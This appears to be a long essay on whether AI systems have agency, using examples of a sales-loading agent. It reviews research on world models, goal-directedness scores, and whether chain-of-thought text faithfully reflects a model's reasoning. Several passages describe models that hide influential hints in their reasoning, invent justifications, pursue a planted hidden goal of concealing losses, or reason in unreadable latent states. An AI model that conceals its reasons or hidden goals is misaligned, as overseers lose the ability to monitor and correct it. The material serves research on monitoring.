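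Timaite and Castelle borrow a description of agency as flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame an agent for what it does and recognise that it has certain rights and duties. Both can be spread over several people and things. For example, it is fairly clear who is answerable for a collision when someone is walking down a street, but less clear when the person is sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed.

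They examined influential definitions of AI agents from the 1990s and found that most covered control and the design of behaviour but left out accountability. They also suspect that companies may call current products agents because it is convenient to blame "the agent" when something goes wrong. In their own account, they ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure or expect it to return a gift. Blaming L would have little point, because it starts again the next night with no memory of the complaint.

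The argument works well for accountability, which depends on what people expect of one another and on the law. California, for instance, has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate, and withdrawing it can change what a car may do without changing how it drives. But this doesn't show that every aspect of agency depends on attribution. Timaite and Castelle count flexibility as one of the two sides of agency, and an engineer can test much of it by changing L's circumstances. L would still find the sales file on the new server if everyone at the company stopped calling it an agent.

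People can also attribute agency wrongly. If the engineer believed that P would look for a missing file, she would discover her mistake the first night the file moved. Timaite and Castelle could reply that she was wrong only about P's flexibility, and that agency in the full sense also requires accountability. The disagreement is then partly about how much the word "agency" should cover. Someone who uses it to mean the capacity to steer outcomes can accept most of what the two authors say about blame. If L loads the wrong sales figures, testing how well it adapts may help explain the error, but the company is still accountable for it.

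## Can behaviour alone show that a system pursues a goal?

A machine could in principle hold an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a list. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block thought this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, however good its replies were.

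We can imagine a similar table for System L that lists every possible sequence of tool results and the tool call L would make next. Nobody could build it because there are too many possible sequences to list, just as there are too many possible prompts. If it existed, it would have the same policy as L, even for sequences that L never receives.

The example proves that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. No test of behaviour, however long, could distinguish L from its complete table. Block concluded that a system's intelligence depends partly on how it produces its replies.

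The example doesn't prove that the table lacks agency. If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes, the table has as much as L, because on an unusual night it would unpack the archive, reorder the dates and get the sales into the database by six. The table does no thinking of its own, since whoever filled it in had already worked out what to do. That is a good reason to deny that it reasons, and anyone who holds that agents must act for reasons can deny that it is an agent.

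In practice, an engineer might encounter a partial table, such as a program with a branch for each situation its developers thought of. If it handles a share $f$ of possible situations and fails in the rest, its chance of passing $k$ randomly chosen tests is $f^k$. A table that covers half the situations has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests. One that covers 90 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20, but only about a 0.003 per cent chance of passing 100. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out most of the tables that anyone could build, provided the tests include situations the developers didn't foresee.

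### What success under many changes requires

A system that did well after enough different changes to its surroundings would have to contain information about causes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider a system that observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a utility. An experimenter changes the surroundings, for instance by fixing a variable's value, either with certainty or with some probability, and tells the system what she has changed. If the system makes the best decision after every such change, she can use its decisions to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the utility.

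The proof looks for the point at which the best decision switches. In an example adapted from the paper, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease that no test can detect. Treating someone who has the disease is worth 1 more than doing nothing, and treating someone who doesn't is worth 1 less. Suppose that a share $p$ of patients normally have the disease, but the doctor moves to a ward where an earlier drug has cured a random share $q$ of them. The advantage of treating a patient is then

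$$(1-q)p-\bigl[1-(1-q)p\bigr]=2(1-q)p-1.$$

An observer who doesn't know $p$ can vary $q$ and see when the doctor stops treating patients. If that happens at $q=0.375$, the advantage must be zero there, so $p=1/(2\times0.625)=0.8$. The observer can then repeat this on a ward where every patient has had a vaccine. If the switching point moves, the vaccine affects the disease. With enough changes of this kind, the observer can work out which things cause which from the doctor's decisions alone.

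The theorem requires that the decision doesn't alter the things that determine the utility, as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the rain. It also requires that the best decision depends on the state of the surroundings and that the observer knows the utility function. The proof leaves out rare cases where the numbers balance exactly. If the system makes small mistakes, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and can miss weak causes. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

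L doesn't meet the first condition, because its job is to change the database. The paper says the result should extend to such cases but doesn't prove it.

### New goals in the same surroundings

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that condition and vary the goal instead of the surroundings. Their agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change what it faces next. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can reach each state from any other, and that the probability of each result of an action never changes. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

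A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent must do reasonably well at every goal with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. Its chance of success has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the probability that an action in a given state leads to some other state, the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

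$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.7$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose an upload works with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to learn that number from the agent's choices alone. She gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. If its first action is A, it succeeds when at most $k$ of its next ten uploads work. If its first action is B, it succeeds when more than $k$ work. The agent can't affect how many uploads work, so it can only pick the better bet.

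| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ uploads work | Better first action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | A |

The agent switches from B to A at seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A longer series of uploads would give a more precise estimate. The experimenter can do the same for every state and action without looking inside the agent.

An agent's choices can reveal how likely its actions are to lead to particular states only if its goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent only has to get the next state right, even perfect choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

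They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to systems like L, which certainly fail at some goals, though L's surroundings are far more complicated.

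An agent needs more knowledge to handle new surroundings than to handle new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can learn to predict the pair without learning which causes the other. It can then pursue any goal that involves them, but it may fail when someone changes one separately. So a system that follows new instructions well may understand less about causes than one that copes with changed surroundings.

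*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state. For agents that randomise, $\delta$ must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between A and B by tossing a coin and still get at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

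Oddly, the result for agents with limited sight holds even when all states look the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof concern the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first choice, moving at random is good enough, because the theorem doesn't penalise delay. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay mattered, as it does for L, which has to finish by six. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, approach limited sight differently, by letting the experimenter return the agent to an earlier situation and question it again. An engineer could do that with L by restoring the same record several times.

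None of these theorems refutes Block. They apply to any policy, however a system produces it, so a complete lookup table that met their conditions would contain a world model too. Similarly, a reader can work out the period of the tides from a printed tide table, but the table doesn't use that period for anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorems do rule out success across a wide range of tasks without the information that success requires.

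They are also based on success at goals that an experimenter has set. When a system fails, they can't show whether it lacked the ability or didn't make full use of it.

### Ability and the use of it

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak system can score highly if it does its best. They object that measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness ignore differences in ability. The formula is

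$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R$ is the result on the task, $\pi$ is what the model does, $\pi_0$ is random choice, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best that a system with the model's abilities could do. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities, and 0 means no better than chance.

The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful model would take several and average them.

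Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's measuring ability, fully used, would produce 16.0 centimetres, and its actual towers average 15.8. Its score is

$$\frac{15.8-15.0}{16.0-15.0}=0.8.$$

With three blocks to choose from, a player who knew every height exactly would average 16.25 centimetres. Compared with that player, the model would score only $0.8/1.25=0.64$. The difference between 0.64 and 0.8 is due to the model's limited ability to measure.

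To find out what full use of ability would produce, Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on the parts of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a player who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements.
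- Cognitive effort: given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out the two equal towers and then build them, with a 20 per cent chance that a random action replaces the chosen one, and a 20 per cent chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash from Google. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks, and excluded runs that the model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps.

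Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't be certain that those two fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

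The scores measured how well each model did relative to its abilities. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than the others on the full task. The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the shortfall.

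The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on information gathering but left them well below its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

The method requires a task with clear parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If a model held back on the subtask, the method would give it too high a score. In the example above, if the model had also measured carelessly in the separate test, its full ability might have appeared to be 15.8 centimetres. It would then have scored 1 without building taller towers. The formula also assumes that the model's only goal is the one in the prompt. A model trained to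 give short answers may stop measuring early because it is also trying to be brief.

An engineer could apply the same idea to L. Suppose L can find the file, repair it and load it, each with a 95 per cent success rate. If errors in the three steps are independent, L would complete the job $0.95^3\approx86$ per cent of the time if it fully used its abilities. If L actually completed the job 60 per cent of the time, and random tool calls never completed it, L's score would be about 0.70.

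All eight models are now superseded, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Newer reasoning models would be the most useful to test.

### Looking inside a model as it finds its way

A model can also fail because its picture of its surroundings is wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a picture inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to move step by step to a goal square on a grid. It received the whole grid as text at every step, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

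The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares on a side, and from fully open to mazes with only one route between any two points. The model usually chose a best move, but did so less often on harder grids, with the rate falling from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Turning a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts.

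The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

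The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason and trained probes on them to identify the contents of each square. The best probe, a small neural network, was right about 70 to 76 per cent of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers treated its output as the model's internal map of its surroundings and checked which moves would be best on that map.

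| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that were best on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone couldn't have supported that conclusion, because a move in the wrong direction looks the same whether the model is wrong about where the goal is or isn't pursuing it.

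The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A wrong map makes some wrong moves look right by chance, so we would need to know how many mistakes an equally blurred but unrelated map would explain. The decoded map also explains the smallest share of mistakes in mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes. For most wall densities, the real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does.

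The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. The best probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent using activations recorded before. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer plans, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Guessing among four directions each time would succeed in 0.1 per cent, but random guessing is a low standard because people and programs crossing a grid often move several squares in the same direction.

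A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced activations with ones recorded when the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's move changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid comes close to showing it a different grid. Changing a single layer where the probes had found the map didn't affect the move. The study shows that the model contains a rough map, but not that it uses the map to choose its moves.

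### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither kind of evidence can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score shows only that a system fits the model an observer chose to describe it.

Their main argument against behavioural tests is that goals have no natural level of detail. When a mouse heads for some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food now instead of later. An observer can always make the goal more specific by adding another condition. The same problem applies to L, which may be trying to load this file, load each day's sales, or do whatever its prompt asks.

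Experiments can separate many of these goals. Someone can replace the cheese with bread, delay it, or offer two pieces, just as an engineer can change L's instruction or give it a false report of success. There will always be a finer distinction left to test, as with any measurement, but we can know that L steers towards a full database and away from an empty one without knowing its goal in every detail.

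Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in the same maze. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits measuring goals in practice in groups such as System C, but a quantity that is hard to compute may still be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle some other problem cases by taking ability into account.

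Internal tests have a different weakness, because two systems can pursue the same goal with different internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

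The experiment shows how badly a probe of raw weights can do when the same task has many solutions. It has less bearing on Arghal and colleagues' study, which examined activations in a single model as it worked. It may also count in favour of behavioural tests, because if many mechanisms can perform the same function, the function may be easier to recognise than the mechanism. Running each network on examples from both tasks would presumably show which task it had learned, even though the probe detected no pattern in the weights.

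Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, where observers could record how persistently a system acts or how it responds to social norms without first deciding what its goal is. They don't object to using existing measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. They acknowledge that simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI systems.

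### A result that would decide the matter

One weakness of the existing studies is that nobody knows independently what goal the system has. An experiment could avoid this by giving systems known goals. Researchers might train twenty copies of L's model. Ten would always try to get the correct sales into the database. The other ten would do the same unless a rare condition occurred, such as a particular shop closing, in which case they would try to conceal that shop's losses by any means available.

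One team could test the copies in any circumstances it chose but would see only the copies' behaviour. Another team could run the same number of tests and also read and alter the copies' activations. Before anyone ran the final trials, both teams would have to say which copies had the second goal and predict what each copy would do in new circumstances.

If the second team did clearly better, behaviour would not be enough in practice, because the internal evidence would have revealed a goal that reasonable tests had missed. The result would be especially convincing if, by altering the activations that represented the goal, that team could make a copy pursue a different goal using different methods on different nights. That would provide the causal link missing from the study of GPT-OSS-20B. If both teams did equally well, the internal evidence would have added nothing to the behavioural evidence.

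The same experiment could test Rajcic and Søgaard's claim if several teams used different definitions of a goal. Their claim would look strong if the teams reached conflicting verdicts and all predicted the final trials equally well. If the teams mostly agreed, or the teams using one definition consistently predicted better than the rest, the choice of definition would matter much less than they suggest. No result could distinguish L from Block's complete table, since the two would behave alike in every trial. Whether the table counts as an agent depends on what we mean by "agent".

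## Does written reasoning bear on whether a system has agency?

System L writes a sentence or so before each tool call, while System M makes the same calls without writing anything. L can seem more like an agent because its text reads like someone thinking through a job. That impression may rest on any of three claims:

- Necessity: a system must write a chain of thought to have agency.
- Evidence: a chain of thought makes it more likely that a system has agency.
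- Deliberation: writing the chain of thought is how the system works out what to do.

If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, the necessity claim is false, because M gets the sales into the database as often as L does. The deliberation claim could still be true of L. L's model may work out in writing that the dates need reordering while M's model works it out internally, just as one person does a sum on paper and another does it in their head.

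Text can also be deliberation without being evidence of agency. System P's model could write a page about which column names match, and its answer could depend on every line, but P would still run a fixed list of steps. L's text could be evidence of agency even if it played no part in deliberation. Suppose L's model always selected a call internally and then wrote an accurate sentence about why the call would help. An engineer could learn L's goal from those sentences, even if deleting them would not change what L did.

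Writing could be necessary for long jobs without being deliberation or good evidence of agency. If every system had to write something to get through a long job, but a row of dots worked as well as words, the words would not be deliberation. Writing would also be poor evidence of agency, since chatbots write too.

Researchers often take something like the deliberation claim for granted, though experiments can test it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

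### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

If the database rejects L's file and L writes that the dates are in the wrong order, an engineer can pause L before its next tool call, change that text and let L continue.

| Test | What the engineer does | What L might do if it depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Deletes the sentence about the dates | Tries the same load again |
| Corruption | Replaces the sentence with one saying that the file is empty | Messages the engineer on call |
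| Filler | Replaces all the text with dots | Tries the same load again |

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran tests like these on Claude models. The text mattered much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that the models could still reach the right answer after the researchers cut the text short or added errors to it. To check whether the exact wording carried a hidden message, Lanham and colleagues also reworded the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more reworded reasoning they supplied, the more often the model reached its original answer, so the meaning seems to have mattered more than the exact wording.

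Model size also made a difference. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that, within one family of models, the one with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. A large model may need the reasoning less because the question is easy for it. The format of the reasoning also matters. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Corrupting that text changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

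Neither outcome of these tests is easy to interpret. If L still reorders the dates after losing its text, its model may have worked out the problem again from the database's error message, which is still in the prompt, just as someone who was relying on notes may redo a sum in their head after losing them. And if L messages the engineer because of a forged sentence about an empty file, that doesn't prove L's own sentences usually have as much influence.

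### Influences the text leaves out

In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and leave the model's written reasoning unedited. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts, for example with an answer suggested by a supposed expert (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the answers differ with and without the bias and the reasoning never mentions it, something other than the written reasoning must be influencing the answer.

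In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

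Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. But small differences between models may mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. In one of their other tests, they replaced the whole text with three dots and counted the text as faithful if the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed at least one other test. Similarly, if a comment in the folder nudged L towards one of two suitable scripts, and L's text mentioned only the column names, those names might still have influenced its choice.

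Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes gave the same answer to contradictory questions and argued for it differently each time. Models trained to reason did this less, but still did it.

### Agents with their reasoning switched off or swapped

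Most of these tests use exam questions. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) instead tested agents on a task in which they had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. Between commands, the agent sometimes saw a notice that a background job had switched a particular file's lock, but the notice didn't include whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out only by combining the opening list of locks with later events, all of which stayed in its prompt.

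The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. With reasoning on, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3 per cent, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2 per cent with reasoning off and 3.4 to 4.8 per cent with it on.

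They then took 400 saved moments for each model and supplied different text before the next command. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning written for a different history | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of which files are locked | 31.7% | 15.6% |
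| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Dots in place of written reasoning hardly helped, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning. Even a correct table of the locks helped less than the model's own reasoning, which also connected the locks to the commands the task allowed.

The most direct test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Neither model moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning from the other history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the agents seem to have followed the plan in the text more than the facts it stated. In another set of pairs, where the background job had switched the lock once, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but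 had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

Much of the agent's performance in this task depended on the written reasoning. Turning off the reasoning produced a worse agent with a different policy, rather than anything like M. To build M, developers would need a model that can do internally what L's model does in writing.

Reasoning also made the agents more responsive to change. Mouseli and Moayedi scored this from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall response to a newly switched lock. When the agents kept notes from earlier steps, reasoning before the current command raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.07 to 0.33. Written reasoning can therefore make a system more adaptable, which matters on the causal view of agency, even if another system could adapt equally well without it.

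Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for the point at which models' actions stop matching their written reasoning. In simulated poker, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated conclusion only 0.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 per cent. The conclusions followed less reliably from the reasoning before them. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, it estimated the inputs correctly, restated its own rule and then contradicted it in its conclusion.

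Written reasoning can make an agent perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a controller model that tried to solve a computational problem in its written reasoning and got it wrong. With reasoning turned off, the same model correctly sent the problem to a code tool.

### Decisions that come before the text

A model may favour an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B from just before each model began to reason. Given one run that would end in a tool call and one that wouldn't, the best probes told them apart more than 90 per cent of the time. The question itself may often have made the decision predictable.

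To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the average activations for "no tool" from those for "tool" and used the difference to push the model towards either choice. The strongest pushes changed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Pushes based on an unrelated distinction changed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. The model normally declined, but after the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

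In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) pushed models towards wrong answers in a similar way. The models sometimes made up facts to support these answers, and sometimes drew conclusions that didn't follow from what they had written.

These experiments show that a model can write a justification for a choice imposed on it from outside. They don't show that the choice is usually settled before the text could affect it. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing the model towards a choice while it wrote, so the push may have worked partly by changing the text. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B was easier to push with reasoning on than off. The probes' early and final readings agreed more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, so reasoning may also have changed some decisions.

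### When a task needs written steps

How much the written reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at different points in their reasoning and tried to predict their final answers in three ways. They used a probe, made the model answer at once, and asked another model to judge from the text so far.

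On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the answer could be read from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227. Whether the deliberation claim is true of a model may therefore depend on the question.

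A theoretical argument explains why some tasks require written reasoning. A standard language model passes each input through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token, so the model can take only a limited number of successive steps between tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by the longest chain of simple operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, since $\log_2 8=3$.

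For Google's Gemma 3 27B model with $T$ tokens of text, the depth is at most

$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T.$$

For the longest text the model accepts, that comes to 11,662 steps. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to about 1,000 times as many. Under widely held assumptions in mathematics, some planning problems cannot be solved in a short chain of steps, so a model of this kind would have to write out part of its reasoning to solve large enough examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the calculation to exclude giant lookup tables such as Block's, because a table can replace a long chain of steps with one enormous list.

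The file-lock task is well within this limit. Each event switches a lock, sets it or leaves it alone, and a model could combine seven such events in three rounds of pairing. Qwen3-8B apparently needed to write because it hadn't learned to do this internally, not because its design made that impossible. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) recommends treating the text less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. The text can serve that purpose without recording every influence on the model.

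### Reasoning that leaves no readable text

Developers can also let a model take many steps without writing. In a design called COCONUT, the model takes the list of numbers it has just computed and feeds it back to itself as the next input, instead of turning it into a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

$$e_{t+1}=g(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state at step $t$, $e_{t+1}$ is its next input, and $g$ either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports that one such internal state can hold several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written chain usually follows one at a time.

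*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same group of layers repeatedly before each word instead of writing out its reasoning. Its results improve with more repetitions.

These designs increase the amount of reasoning that nobody can read. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 internal steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens, its unreadable chain could grow from 11,662 operations to more than 11 million. If a model could also save its internal states from one query to the next and keep working on them, the chain would have no fixed limit.

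In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report a version of this measure, and find that it has grown slowly in models with published weights. The measure treats ordinary written tokens as readable even if further training has made the text hard to follow, so a low figure doesn't guarantee clear reasoning. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

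M could use a model of this kind. It might then take thousands of steps to work out each tool call without writing any reasoning that an engineer could read. So even the truth of the weaker claim, that agents need written reasoning for long, difficult tasks, depends on how developers design the model.

### Wrong reasons for real actions

People also give mistaken accounts of why they act. In an experiment the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. The result closely resembles that of the hint tests on language models.

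A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings has still chosen them. If the shop had run out, she could have gone to another shop. Her mistake shows that she doesn't fully know how she makes choices, but it isn't evidence that she can't pursue a goal.

The comparison is limited because the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, whereas L writes before it acts. L's text goes into the prompt for the next call, so it could influence what L does. In that respect, L is more like someone talking themselves through a recipe.

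If an engineer can delete or rewrite L's text without changing its tool calls, the text is weak evidence that L deliberates in writing. L might be deliberating internally, or following a habit from training. Either way, it can still find a file that has moved to a new server and load it by six. The result matters more to people who think agents must act for reasons, because L's text was the most visible sign that it had reasons.

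Misleading text can still cause practical problems. Suppose L writes that it is reordering the dates because the database rejected them, but it has actually learned to reorder dates after any failed load. An engineer who trusted the text would expect L to leave correct dates alone. She could check by giving L a file with correct dates and making the load fail for some other reason.

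## Telling agency from orchestration: the criteria applied to one task

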